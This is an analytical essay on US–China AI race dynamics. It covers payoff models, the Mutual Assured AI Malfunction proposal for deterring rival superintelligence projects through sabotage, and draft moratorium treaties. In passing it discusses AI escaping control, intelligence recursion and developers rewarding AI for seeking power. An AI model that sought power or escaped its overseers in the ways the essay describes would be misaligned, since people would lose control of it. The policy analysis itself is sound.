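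There is less evidence about rhetoric. Shortly before the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Trump administration released an AI plan that opened with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, though a believable one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that cooperation became harder after governments left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes and Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Beijing remained willing to talk, however. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents.

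The clearest example of one side reacting to the other is the American response to China. China's 2017 plan helped start the fear of a race in Washington. The Pentagon's request for AI funding then rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors warned of the Chinese threat. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks cited it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. If an ordinary Chinese industrial plan and one good model could provoke this reaction in the United States, an American Manhattan Project for AGI could plausibly provoke an equally strong one in China. Rhodium Group's *the real stakes of the ai race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed the literature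 on an "AI cold war" and found critics warning of a similar, self-reinforcing militarization.

### How much influence would be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that racing could be self-fulfilling. A state that races may convince its rival that the prize is real, that the rival must race too to avoid domination, and that mutual restraint is hopeless. This matters because the argument that racing is a dominant strategy assumes that one state's choice does not affect the other's.

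Suppose there is a 40% chance that China races if the United States holds back. The table uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's four sets of payoffs to compare holding back with two kinds of racing, one that leaves this chance at 40% and one that raises it to 80%.

| Payoffs | US holds back | US races, China's chance stays at 40% | US races, China's chance rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing view | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
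| Costlier race | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Smaller prize | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Working cooperation | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

If American conduct has no effect on China, racing is better in every version except the last. If it has this large an effect, holding back is better in every version except the first. That includes the costlier race, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With those payoffs, the United States should hold back if racing would raise the chance of a Chinese race by more than about 33 percentage points. Nobody has measured the real effect. For American conduct to influence China at all, China would also have to see what the United States was doing in time to respond.

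### Whether restraint would let China catch up

China might use any American restraint to catch up, as is commonly argued, but taking the lead would be harder than catching up. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Suppose they were nine months behind and American developers stopped for a year. Chinese developers could reach the American frontier after nine months, but would then have nobody to copy. If this cut their speed to a third, they would end the year one month ahead instead of three.

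This would still harm the United States, because it would have given up its lead. The result would be disastrous if China then crossed a threshold that brought dominance, but tolerable if dominance required a wide lead. The United States could reduce the risk by keeping its chip controls while it slowed down. But those controls would make the slowdown look less like restraint to China, which would be pausing while behind, with no means of catching up.

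### If China is certain to race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Under their payoffs, though, the state does better by racing, since holding back earns 0 and a mutual race earns at least 1. Racing is also the better choice in the model by Abraham and colleagues, because a second racer adds no danger there. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a second racer does add danger, so a state that fears catastrophe enough should pause even if its rival races.

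The United States would then have to weigh the added danger against the better chance of winning. Suppose racing would cut the chance of a Chinese victory from 30% to 10% but raise the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. Racing would be worthwhile unless catastrophe was more than four times as bad as a Chinese victory. If China's shortage of chips meant that racing cut the chance of a Chinese victory only from 10% to 5%, for the same added risk, racing would not be worthwhile if catastrophe was any worse than a Chinese victory.

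The case against racing is therefore much weaker if China is certain to race, but it doesn't disappear. Even if the United States won, it could still misuse the technology or lose control of it. It might also be able to stay ahead without cutting safety, by protecting its model weights and using its large advantage in computing chips. But it could no longer hope that its own restraint would be enough to make China hold back. It would need some other way to change China's choice, such as a threat or an enforceable bargain.

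## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that can't rely on its rival's restraint could threaten to wreck the rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy around this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, any state that sought AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage its project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count this as racing, even though each state tries to slow the other, because both end up slowing down.

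### Why a state would attack a rival's project

Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. The state would therefore try to disable the rival's project rather than wait.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion in which people might lose control, so even a state's allies would have reason to object if it started one.

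Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage is feasible. Frontier developers need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending all of this would take time and money that a developer would rather use to get ahead.

A state would begin by spying on the project. If it saw a recursion coming, it could sabotage the project covertly, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally to physical attacks on data centers or even on targets unrelated to AI. The milder steps come first so that the rival can back down before physical attacks begin.

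### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to emerge without a treaty, because states already have the motive and the means, but they think it could escalate into war if states don't manage it carefully. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They also want states to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to leave their projects unfortified. Inspections would help each side distinguish a recursion from a data center that only runs consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can replace it with something easier to verify.

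Deterrence is one part of a three-part strategy that also includes nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation addresses terrorists, who have no data centers to threaten. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard model weights, and models would refuse to help with weapons such as engineered viruses. To stay competitive, a country would build up its strength without seeking dominance, for example by making chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan and by adopting AI in its economy and armed forces.

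These plans can work against deterrence. A laboratory that guards its weights well enough to stop criminals is also harder for a foreign government to watch or sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists staying below the top level of cybersecurity among the policies for someone who wants MAIM to work. A country that builds more data centers for its economy also gives its rival more sites to worry about.

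### What would make the threat work

Two simple conditions illustrate what MAIM requires. First, disruption must be likely enough that the project isn't worth attempting. If a state gains V when its project succeeds and loses L when a rival stops it, the chance of disruption must be greater than V/(V + L). If V is 10 and L is 5, that chance must be more than two-thirds. Second, the threat must be believable, which means the rival must expect more harm from the project's success than from escalation.

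To disrupt a project, a rival has to notice it, be willing to attack it and carry out an attack that works. Suppose a developer will go ahead unless the chance of disruption is at least two-thirds. If the rival has an 80% chance of completing each step, the overall chance of disruption is only about 51%, so the project goes ahead. Each step would need about an 87% chance to deter the developer.

A strong threat is also hard to make believable. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a state expects harm of 25 if its rival succeeds and 100 if a major war breaks out. An action prevents harm equal to 25 times its chance of stopping the project.

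| Threatened action | Chance of stopping the project | Harm prevented | Chance of a major war | Expected cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 5 | 1% | 1 |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 12.5 | 5% | 5 |
| Missile strikes | 80% | 20 | 30% | 30 |

Threats of covert sabotage and cyberattacks are believable but too weak to deter the project, even if the state tries both and has a 60% chance of success. The threat of missile strikes is strong enough but not believable. If the state expected its rival's success to do twice as much harm, missile strikes would prevent 40 units of harm and bring an expected 30 on the state, so the threat would work. MAIM therefore works best between governments that are very afraid of each other's superintelligence and know that the fear is mutual.

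### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI progress is gradual |
| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | Outsiders may not see a project or know how dangerous it is |
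| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Saboteurs may stay anonymous |
| Ability to respond | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Sabotage may fail |
| Control of the technology | Warheads don't launch themselves | AI might escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know the logic | Governments have not yet adopted it |

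The comparison also misleads about timing, because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War did not become open war precisely because neither side could gain by striking first. He and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had already criticized the proposal in 2025, warning that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

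Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They say they drew the parallel with nuclear deterrence only to explain the idea, and add that nuclear deterrence has itself survived many strains on its assumptions. They argue that MAIM doesn't require a state to survive an attack and hit back, or even to know who attacked it, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a project no matter who would carry out the sabotage.

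*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner of an AGI race would dominate the loser in every domain, leaving the loser without a second strike. If that is right, a state cannot credibly threaten to retaliate after losing, so it has to act before its rival succeeds.

But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them. Anonymous sabotage also defeats the purpose of starting with mild attacks, because a government can't heed a warning if it mistakes the damage for a hardware fault or blames the wrong country.

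### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Intelligence agencies can track chips, computing power and data centers, but new algorithms may matter just as much and cannot be photographed. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials because the company had needed far less hardware than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for a rival to confirm it, and it could come from any of a dozen or more laboratories, some spread over many sites.

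Arnold imagines that China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and that American officials mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. Such errors could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has started a recursion, and that spies detect a real one 90% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. After an alarm, the chance that the recursion is real is only about 32%, so a state that attacked after every alarm would hit the wrong target about two times in three. It could wait for better evidence, but a state that fears a sudden breakthrough may think waiting is too dangerous.

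Spying could cause a crisis, because a spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can often steal the means of building it. A government would also have reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, so its rival would have reason to disbelieve any reassuring news.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that frightened states would attack on bad evidence even without MAIM. Agreed transparency measures, they argue, would at least reduce such mistakes. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers an unrestrained race, but a weaker one to someone who wants a less hostile arrangement, because a government that has prepared its sabotage and threatened to use it can go from a false alarm to an attack very quickly.

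### Where to draw the line

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. He finds that its red lines are the most serious problem. A useful red line is one that both sides understand, outsiders can monitor, and a rival can't avoid crossing on the way to the forbidden goal. A recursion makes a poor red line because companies automate their research gradually. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks between March and October 2026, and there was no obvious day on which a rival should have objected.

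Outsiders would also struggle to judge a model's capabilities from its training, because developers can later make it much more capable with better tools and further training. Abecassis adds that some people expect a recursion to move too fast to identify and respond to. If they are right, a state that waited for one to begin would have almost no margin for error.

MIRI also finds the case for transparency circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections a state doesn't know when its threat applies. A state could instead threaten targets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, but its rival would probably treat this as blackmail.

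Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Governments could start with vague lines and clarify them through talks or, if those failed, mild sabotage.

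In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that precise lines also have a drawback, because a rival can safely go right up to them, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept the rival further away. But vague threats work better against a sudden act, such as an attack on a power grid, than against gradual automation, in which each step looks much like the one before.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders could see these more easily and would have more time to respond. But this would amount to a moratorium enforced by threats, and states would have to forgo some benefits of advanced AI while the danger still seemed remote.

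### Whether sabotage would only delay a project

A developer could recover from sabotage by restarting an interrupted training run from a saved copy, rebuilding a damaged data center or moving its work elsewhere. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, but it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a large effect. Rendall and colleagues also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI program.

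Abecassis has seen the same result in tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. The sample is small, as he acknowledges, and the players risked nothing by carrying on.

If sabotage only delays a project, the developer has less to lose by trying. With V still at 10, reducing L from 5 to 1 raises the chance of disruption needed for deterrence from 67% to 91%. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. If so, L is close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter the state.

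Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't stop. The state would have to spend money on defenses instead of research. It might choose a less dangerous method if its rival had tied the threat specifically to a recursion. Fortifying its project and refusing to talk would also reveal its intentions. Delaney adds that a saboteur who tampered with a model, or merely claimed to have, could make a government afraid to use its own AI for military purposes. A saved copy doesn't solve this problem, because the developer may not know which copies are clean. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of MAIM counted even the theft of model weights as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two sides.

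Delay could also be valuable in itself. Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets American AI back by at least six months. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's model, a six-month delay would give safety research all the time it needed to catch up if there were no race, and about half that time if there were one. But safety researchers use the same data centers as everyone else in their company, so the attack might stop their work too.

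### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A state might be too afraid of retaliation to sabotage its rival. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the Trump administration declared that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as evidence that vague red lines work. But if such threats have deterred attacks on the American power grid, they may also deter attacks on American data centers, and China's threat to attack those data centers would then be hard to believe.

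Leaders often fail to carry out threats when doing so would seriously harm their own interests. Mueller sees many examples in the conduct of American and Russian leaders over the past decade, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" and done little to follow through. Mueller adds that a state can make its promise to retaliate more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, because an attack there would almost force it to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers away from civilians, so that sabotage would do less harm and the threat of it would be more believable. A government that wanted to protect its AI from sabotage would have reason to ignore this advice.

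Most governments also regard AI training as normal business and missile strikes on foreign companies as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and a state that sabotages it is defending itself. They expect governments' views to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But by 2026 there was little sign of such a change. Mazarr found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to see a moment of decisive advantage approaching.

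Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it succeeds, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that events will follow the pattern Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

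The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States doesn't back down, which could mean a war or just a race that continues under attack. On these estimates, serious sabotage would fail to make the United States back down about 40% of the time. Delaney's numbers are personal judgments, and a threat that worked perfectly would never have to be carried out. Still, anyone who recommends MAIM has to account for the cases in which it fails.

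### How the standoff could decay

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study, especially if evidence emerges that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is imminent. But they doubt that deterrence would remain safe for long.

They worry most that better defenses would rule out the milder forms of sabotage. A well-funded AI project could use thousands of AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws, and stronger surveillance could keep saboteurs out. A rival that could no longer interfere quietly would be left with missiles. It might then fire on a data center, mistakenly believing that the most advanced system was training there, perhaps because its opponent had begun to hide the work. For much the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues ask states not to fortify their projects, but companies still have to defend themselves against criminals and commercial spies.

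Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect technical progress to make the regime temporary. MAIM relies on AI projects needing huge data centers, which are easy to find and hard to protect. If better algorithms and hardware halved the required number of chips every year, a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years and about 3,100 in five. Developers may also learn to train one system across many small sites. A state could then make progress without giving its rivals an obvious target, though they would fear superintelligence as much as before.

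Deterrence could also affect what kind of AI states build. Each state would want systems that strongly favored it, watched its rivals and pushed back against them by any means short of open escalation. Developers would have reason to reward AI for seeking power, which could make it more likely to turn against humans in general. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that states would train AI to serve their own interests even without deterrence, so they are unsure how much deterrence would add to this danger. Any extra time that deterrence allowed for alignment research might outweigh the danger.

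Finally, MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A leader who doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous won't expect sabotage and may cross a red line without realizing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a saying from nuclear security that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. They are unsure whether a deterrence regime or an open race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war.

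### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Two proposals from 2026 reject the idea that states should leave their AI projects open to attack. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would prepare their societies for AI-enabled terrorism, cyberattacks and failures of control. Frelinger and Mueller's similar "AGI Rideout" strategy draws on the changes that stabilized the nuclear rivalry.

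Mazarr bases his plan on a different forecast, that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, the United States and China have little reason to sabotage each other. He concedes that leaders who believed otherwise might still be tempted to attack, and that promises between the two countries would not be enough by themselves.

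Whether resilience would calm or frighten a rival depends on what is being protected. A missile submarine is useful mainly for retaliation, so an opponent that doesn't attack has little to fear from it. But a well-protected AI project keeps advancing, and if it could end in dominance, better protection gives its rival more to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret, heavily fortified race would invite panic. Mazarr's advice is therefore better if AI advances gradually, and Hendrycks and Khoja's is better if a recursion could produce a sudden leap.

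Resilience is also expensive. Mueller points out that a country pays for most defenses in advance, and attackers can then target whatever remains unprotected. Defenses discourage attacks only if attempting one costs the attacker something, and many ways of attacking an AI company are cheap. He suggests combining protection and threats with rewards, such as transparency or shared technology, that make a rival prefer peace.

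### Time for an agreement, or less trust

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without the means to detect and stop violations. A state that already watches its rival and can sabotage it has part of what it needs to enforce an agreement. Delaney adds that if China were frightened enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also be willing to limit its own in return for an American slowdown.

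The racing view's payoffs illustrate how the threat of sabotage could help. A state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. If sabotage of a lone racer has a 50% chance of succeeding, and success leaves both sides with 1, racing alone is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. If the chance of successful sabotage rises to two-thirds, the state needs to be only about 57% sure.

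False alarms can undo this benefit. If two restrained states had a 25% chance of a payoff of 1 because one mistakenly attacked the other, mutual restraint would be worth only 2.5, the same as racing alone with a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Neither state would then gain by holding back. A threat encourages restraint only if complying makes a state much safer.

Deterrence is therefore more likely to support an agreement than to replace one. Without an agreed limit, each government has to guess what would provoke the other, and each has reason to hide its work and prepare to strike first. Once they have agreed on a limit and a way to check compliance, the same capacity for sabotage can discourage cheating, and a state that keeps the agreement has less to fear. MAIM could still give two governments time to reach an agreement, but only if both used that time to negotiate. If they used it to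 hide their work and strengthen their defenses, they would trust each other less when the delay ended and have fewer ways to interfere short of war.

An agreement between the United States and China would also leave out other nuclear powers. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't hope to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a country in this position might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A deal that reassured China but gave Russia no share in the benefits and no visibility into the projects would not remove that danger.

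## Agreements between rivals

Two governments that want to avoid a race can agree on anything from a telephone line to a complete halt in development. More demanding agreements can make both sides safer, but they also increase what either side could gain by cheating. The table lists six forms of cooperation, starting with the least demanding.

| Form | What the sides exchange | What a cheater gains | What each side must believe |
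|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Warnings about accidents | It keeps an embarrassing secret | The rival won't exploit a warning |
| Shared safety research | Methods and results | Knowledge that also makes its AI stronger | The research improves safety more than it helps the rival catch up |
| Common testing rules | Promises to test models in the same way | Earlier and cheaper releases | The rival's developers really run the tests |
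| Limits on training | Models that each could have built | A better model than its rival's | It would notice a large forbidden project in time |
| Joint project | Staff, chips and sole control of the best AI | Everything the project knows, for secret use at home | The rival can't seize the project or get further alone |
| Moratorium | The chance to win, until agreed conditions are met | Possibly a decisive advantage | The rival fears the technology or the penalties more than it wants the prize |

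### Warnings and shared research

Setting up a hotline carries little risk, because a government that never uses it is no worse off. But a government that uses it to report an escaped AI system admits that its safeguards failed, and may reveal how advanced the system was. If its rival has threatened to sabotage dangerous projects, the report could prompt an attack. A hotline is therefore most useful to governments that have already agreed how they will respond to a warning.

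*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of sharing safety research with a rival. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than the country sharing it. It could expose other secrets, for instance if a study of AI hacking required details of a country's own networks. A rival could also plant a hidden flaw in software that both sides use. Some safety methods inherently improve capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models both better behaved and more useful.

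Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could work together more easily on verification methods and written safety protocols than on shared infrastructure or tests of dangerous capabilities. A method for proving how much compute a developer used doesn't help anyone build a better model, and a protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Rivals also have more reason to trust verification tools they developed together. One side might still hide a flaw that let it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest doing the work in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws. They compare the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so the easiest projects may not be the ones that reduce danger most.

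In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A country leading in AI could similarly share a method that reliably stopped AI from copying or improving itself without permission. But it would have more reason to hesitate, because AI that people can control better is also more useful to them, whereas permissive action links did not make warheads more powerful.

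Researchers already cooperate without waiting for their governments. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

### Common rules and joint projects

Under common testing rules, each government would make its developers test for dangerous capabilities without limiting how capable AI could become. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if developers lost more by breaking such rules than by following them, careful developers would have an advantage over reckless ones. Some groundwork exists, since several Western companies have published safety frameworks and leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary commitments from a think tank under China's industry ministry.

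A developer that skipped the tests would release its model sooner, but one early release would seldom decide a race, so rivals could accept imperfect checks. Testing rules protect nobody unless someone has to act when a model fails. Governments may also try to write standards that favor their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite China's enforcement of telecommunications standards that Chinese companies had shaped, but they consider such abuse the exception.

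In a joint project, rivals would build the most advanced AI together and share the results. This would reduce the advantage of winning a race, which makes a pause easier to sustain in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But each side would give up sole control of its most powerful technology, and a cheater could take what it learned to a secret project at home.

Rivals have pooled money and expertise before, on the International Space Station and on the ITER fusion reactor. But by 2025 ITER was nine years behind schedule, and private companies looked likely to overtake it. A cautious joint AI project would also risk being overtaken unless governments stopped everyone else from building advanced AI, probably through something like a moratorium.

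### MIRI's draft moratorium

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed limits on training in a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, which combined ideas from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much fuller text for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its 15 articles would halt progress toward artificial superintelligence until people could build it safely, which might take decades.

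The agreement would start with the United States and China and aim to include every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, a third country might catch up within a couple of years. The two founders would form an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states, and a technical body would run the inspections. Other members would have to obey amendments that only the council had approved, so countries such as India, France or Russia might refuse to join.

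The draft limits the total number of operations a developer can use for training. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers submit code and data and use only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors must both consent |
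| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, as further training of an existing model | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones. The limit is low partly because nobody knows how much training computation makes a model dangerous.

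Members would have 120 days to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster ten times as large could complete the forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in 73 days, so enforcing the limit depends on finding quite small clusters.

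The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the agreement would fail without this ban. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After five more years at that rate, a training run allowed under the agreement could match one that takes about 240 times as much compute today.

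The draft is weakest on enforcement. The council can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory, a finding that it had cheated, or a call for sanctions against itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on an article that permits "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build ASI may respond with cyberattacks, seizures of chips or military strikes, normally after milder measures have failed. Other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. Enforcement between the two strongest members would therefore depend on the sabotage on which MAIM relies, though an agreed limit would make violations easier to recognize.

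Countries outside the agreement would face the same threat, so they could be attacked for breaking rules they had not accepted. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defense under the United Nations Charter, which is a broad reading of that right. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, who could still rent monitored chips in member countries. For Taiwan, which could not easily sign, Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which it already accepts nuclear inspections.

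Some of the draft's assumptions are out of date. It concentrates on training models and covers their use in less detail, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI became able to automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. OpenAI's agents already do some research tasks without help, so a moratorium signed now would probably have to restrict what existing models may do.

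### The Statement on Superintelligence

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready for such an agreement. The public may be more willing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

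Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the institute, cite its finding that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this figure. But agreeing with that aim is easier than accepting foreign inspectors in American data centers. Public support was also not enough in March 2023, when the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed the call and about 60% of people polled agreed with it, but developers carried on.

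One objection is that a ban would favor China. The American Enterprise Institute made this argument about a pause by the United States alone, which would help China. A mutual ban would stop Chinese developers too. It could still suit China better, because the leading country loses more when everyone stops, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Whether the United States should accept that loss depends on how much danger it would face if it kept going.

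Critics also argue that nobody could enforce a ban because the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right about the payoffs, a ban that consists only of promises would fail, and a treaty would have to change the payoffs. The Statement doesn't change them, because it is a single sentence that provides for no inspectors or penalties.

### Why penalties have to be large

Enforcement, unlike verification, penalizes cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small violations. They find few concrete proposals and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

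This is demanding under the racing view's payoffs, where mutual restraint is worth 3, a mutual race 2, and losing to a lone racer 0. Suppose a cheater wins a prize if its rival doesn't detect the cheating in time. If the rival does, both race, and the cheater gets 2 minus a penalty. The table shows how large the penalty must be to make cheating no better than restraint.

| Value of the prize | 50% chance of detection in time | 80% chance | 95% chance |
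|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.8 | No penalty needed |
| 30 | 26 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 96 | 23 | 4.1 |

A penalty of 2 leaves the cheater as badly off as if its rival had won the race. A larger penalty would have to hurt it more than losing would, and few governments could credibly threaten a nuclear power with that much harm. Early detection therefore matters more than punishment when the prize is very large. If the prize is 100, raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% cuts the necessary penalty from 23 to about 4.

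Sanctions have a mixed record even against countries much weaker than the United States or China. The UN Security Council imposed them on Iran and lifted most of them after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in 2015, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites ten years later. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a weapon in 2006 and kept its program despite the sanctions that followed. The Security Council couldn't impose sanctions on the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. Either country could sanction the other directly, but would also damage its own economy.

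If a country broke an agreement, cutting off its supply of chips would make it harder to keep cheating. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of those chips. Few countries could replace these suppliers. The threat of a cutoff is weaker against China, which already lacks access to many of the best American-designed chips and is building its own chip industry.

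MIRI's draft would change this by giving chip sales between members a presumption of approval. Joining would give China access to chips, which it would lose by cheating. Washington would have to relax the controls that preserve much of its lead. A cutoff would also work slowly, since chips last several years and a cheater could keep using those it had.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could make the penalty for cheating immediate by installing switches that let each permanently shut off the other's AI chips. The two countries could instead place important data centers in third countries, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a license. These measures would deter cheating, but each would also let a rival cripple a country's AI industry during an unrelated crisis. Governments would therefore need to trust each other a good deal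 before accepting them, even though the measures are meant to make up for a lack of trust.

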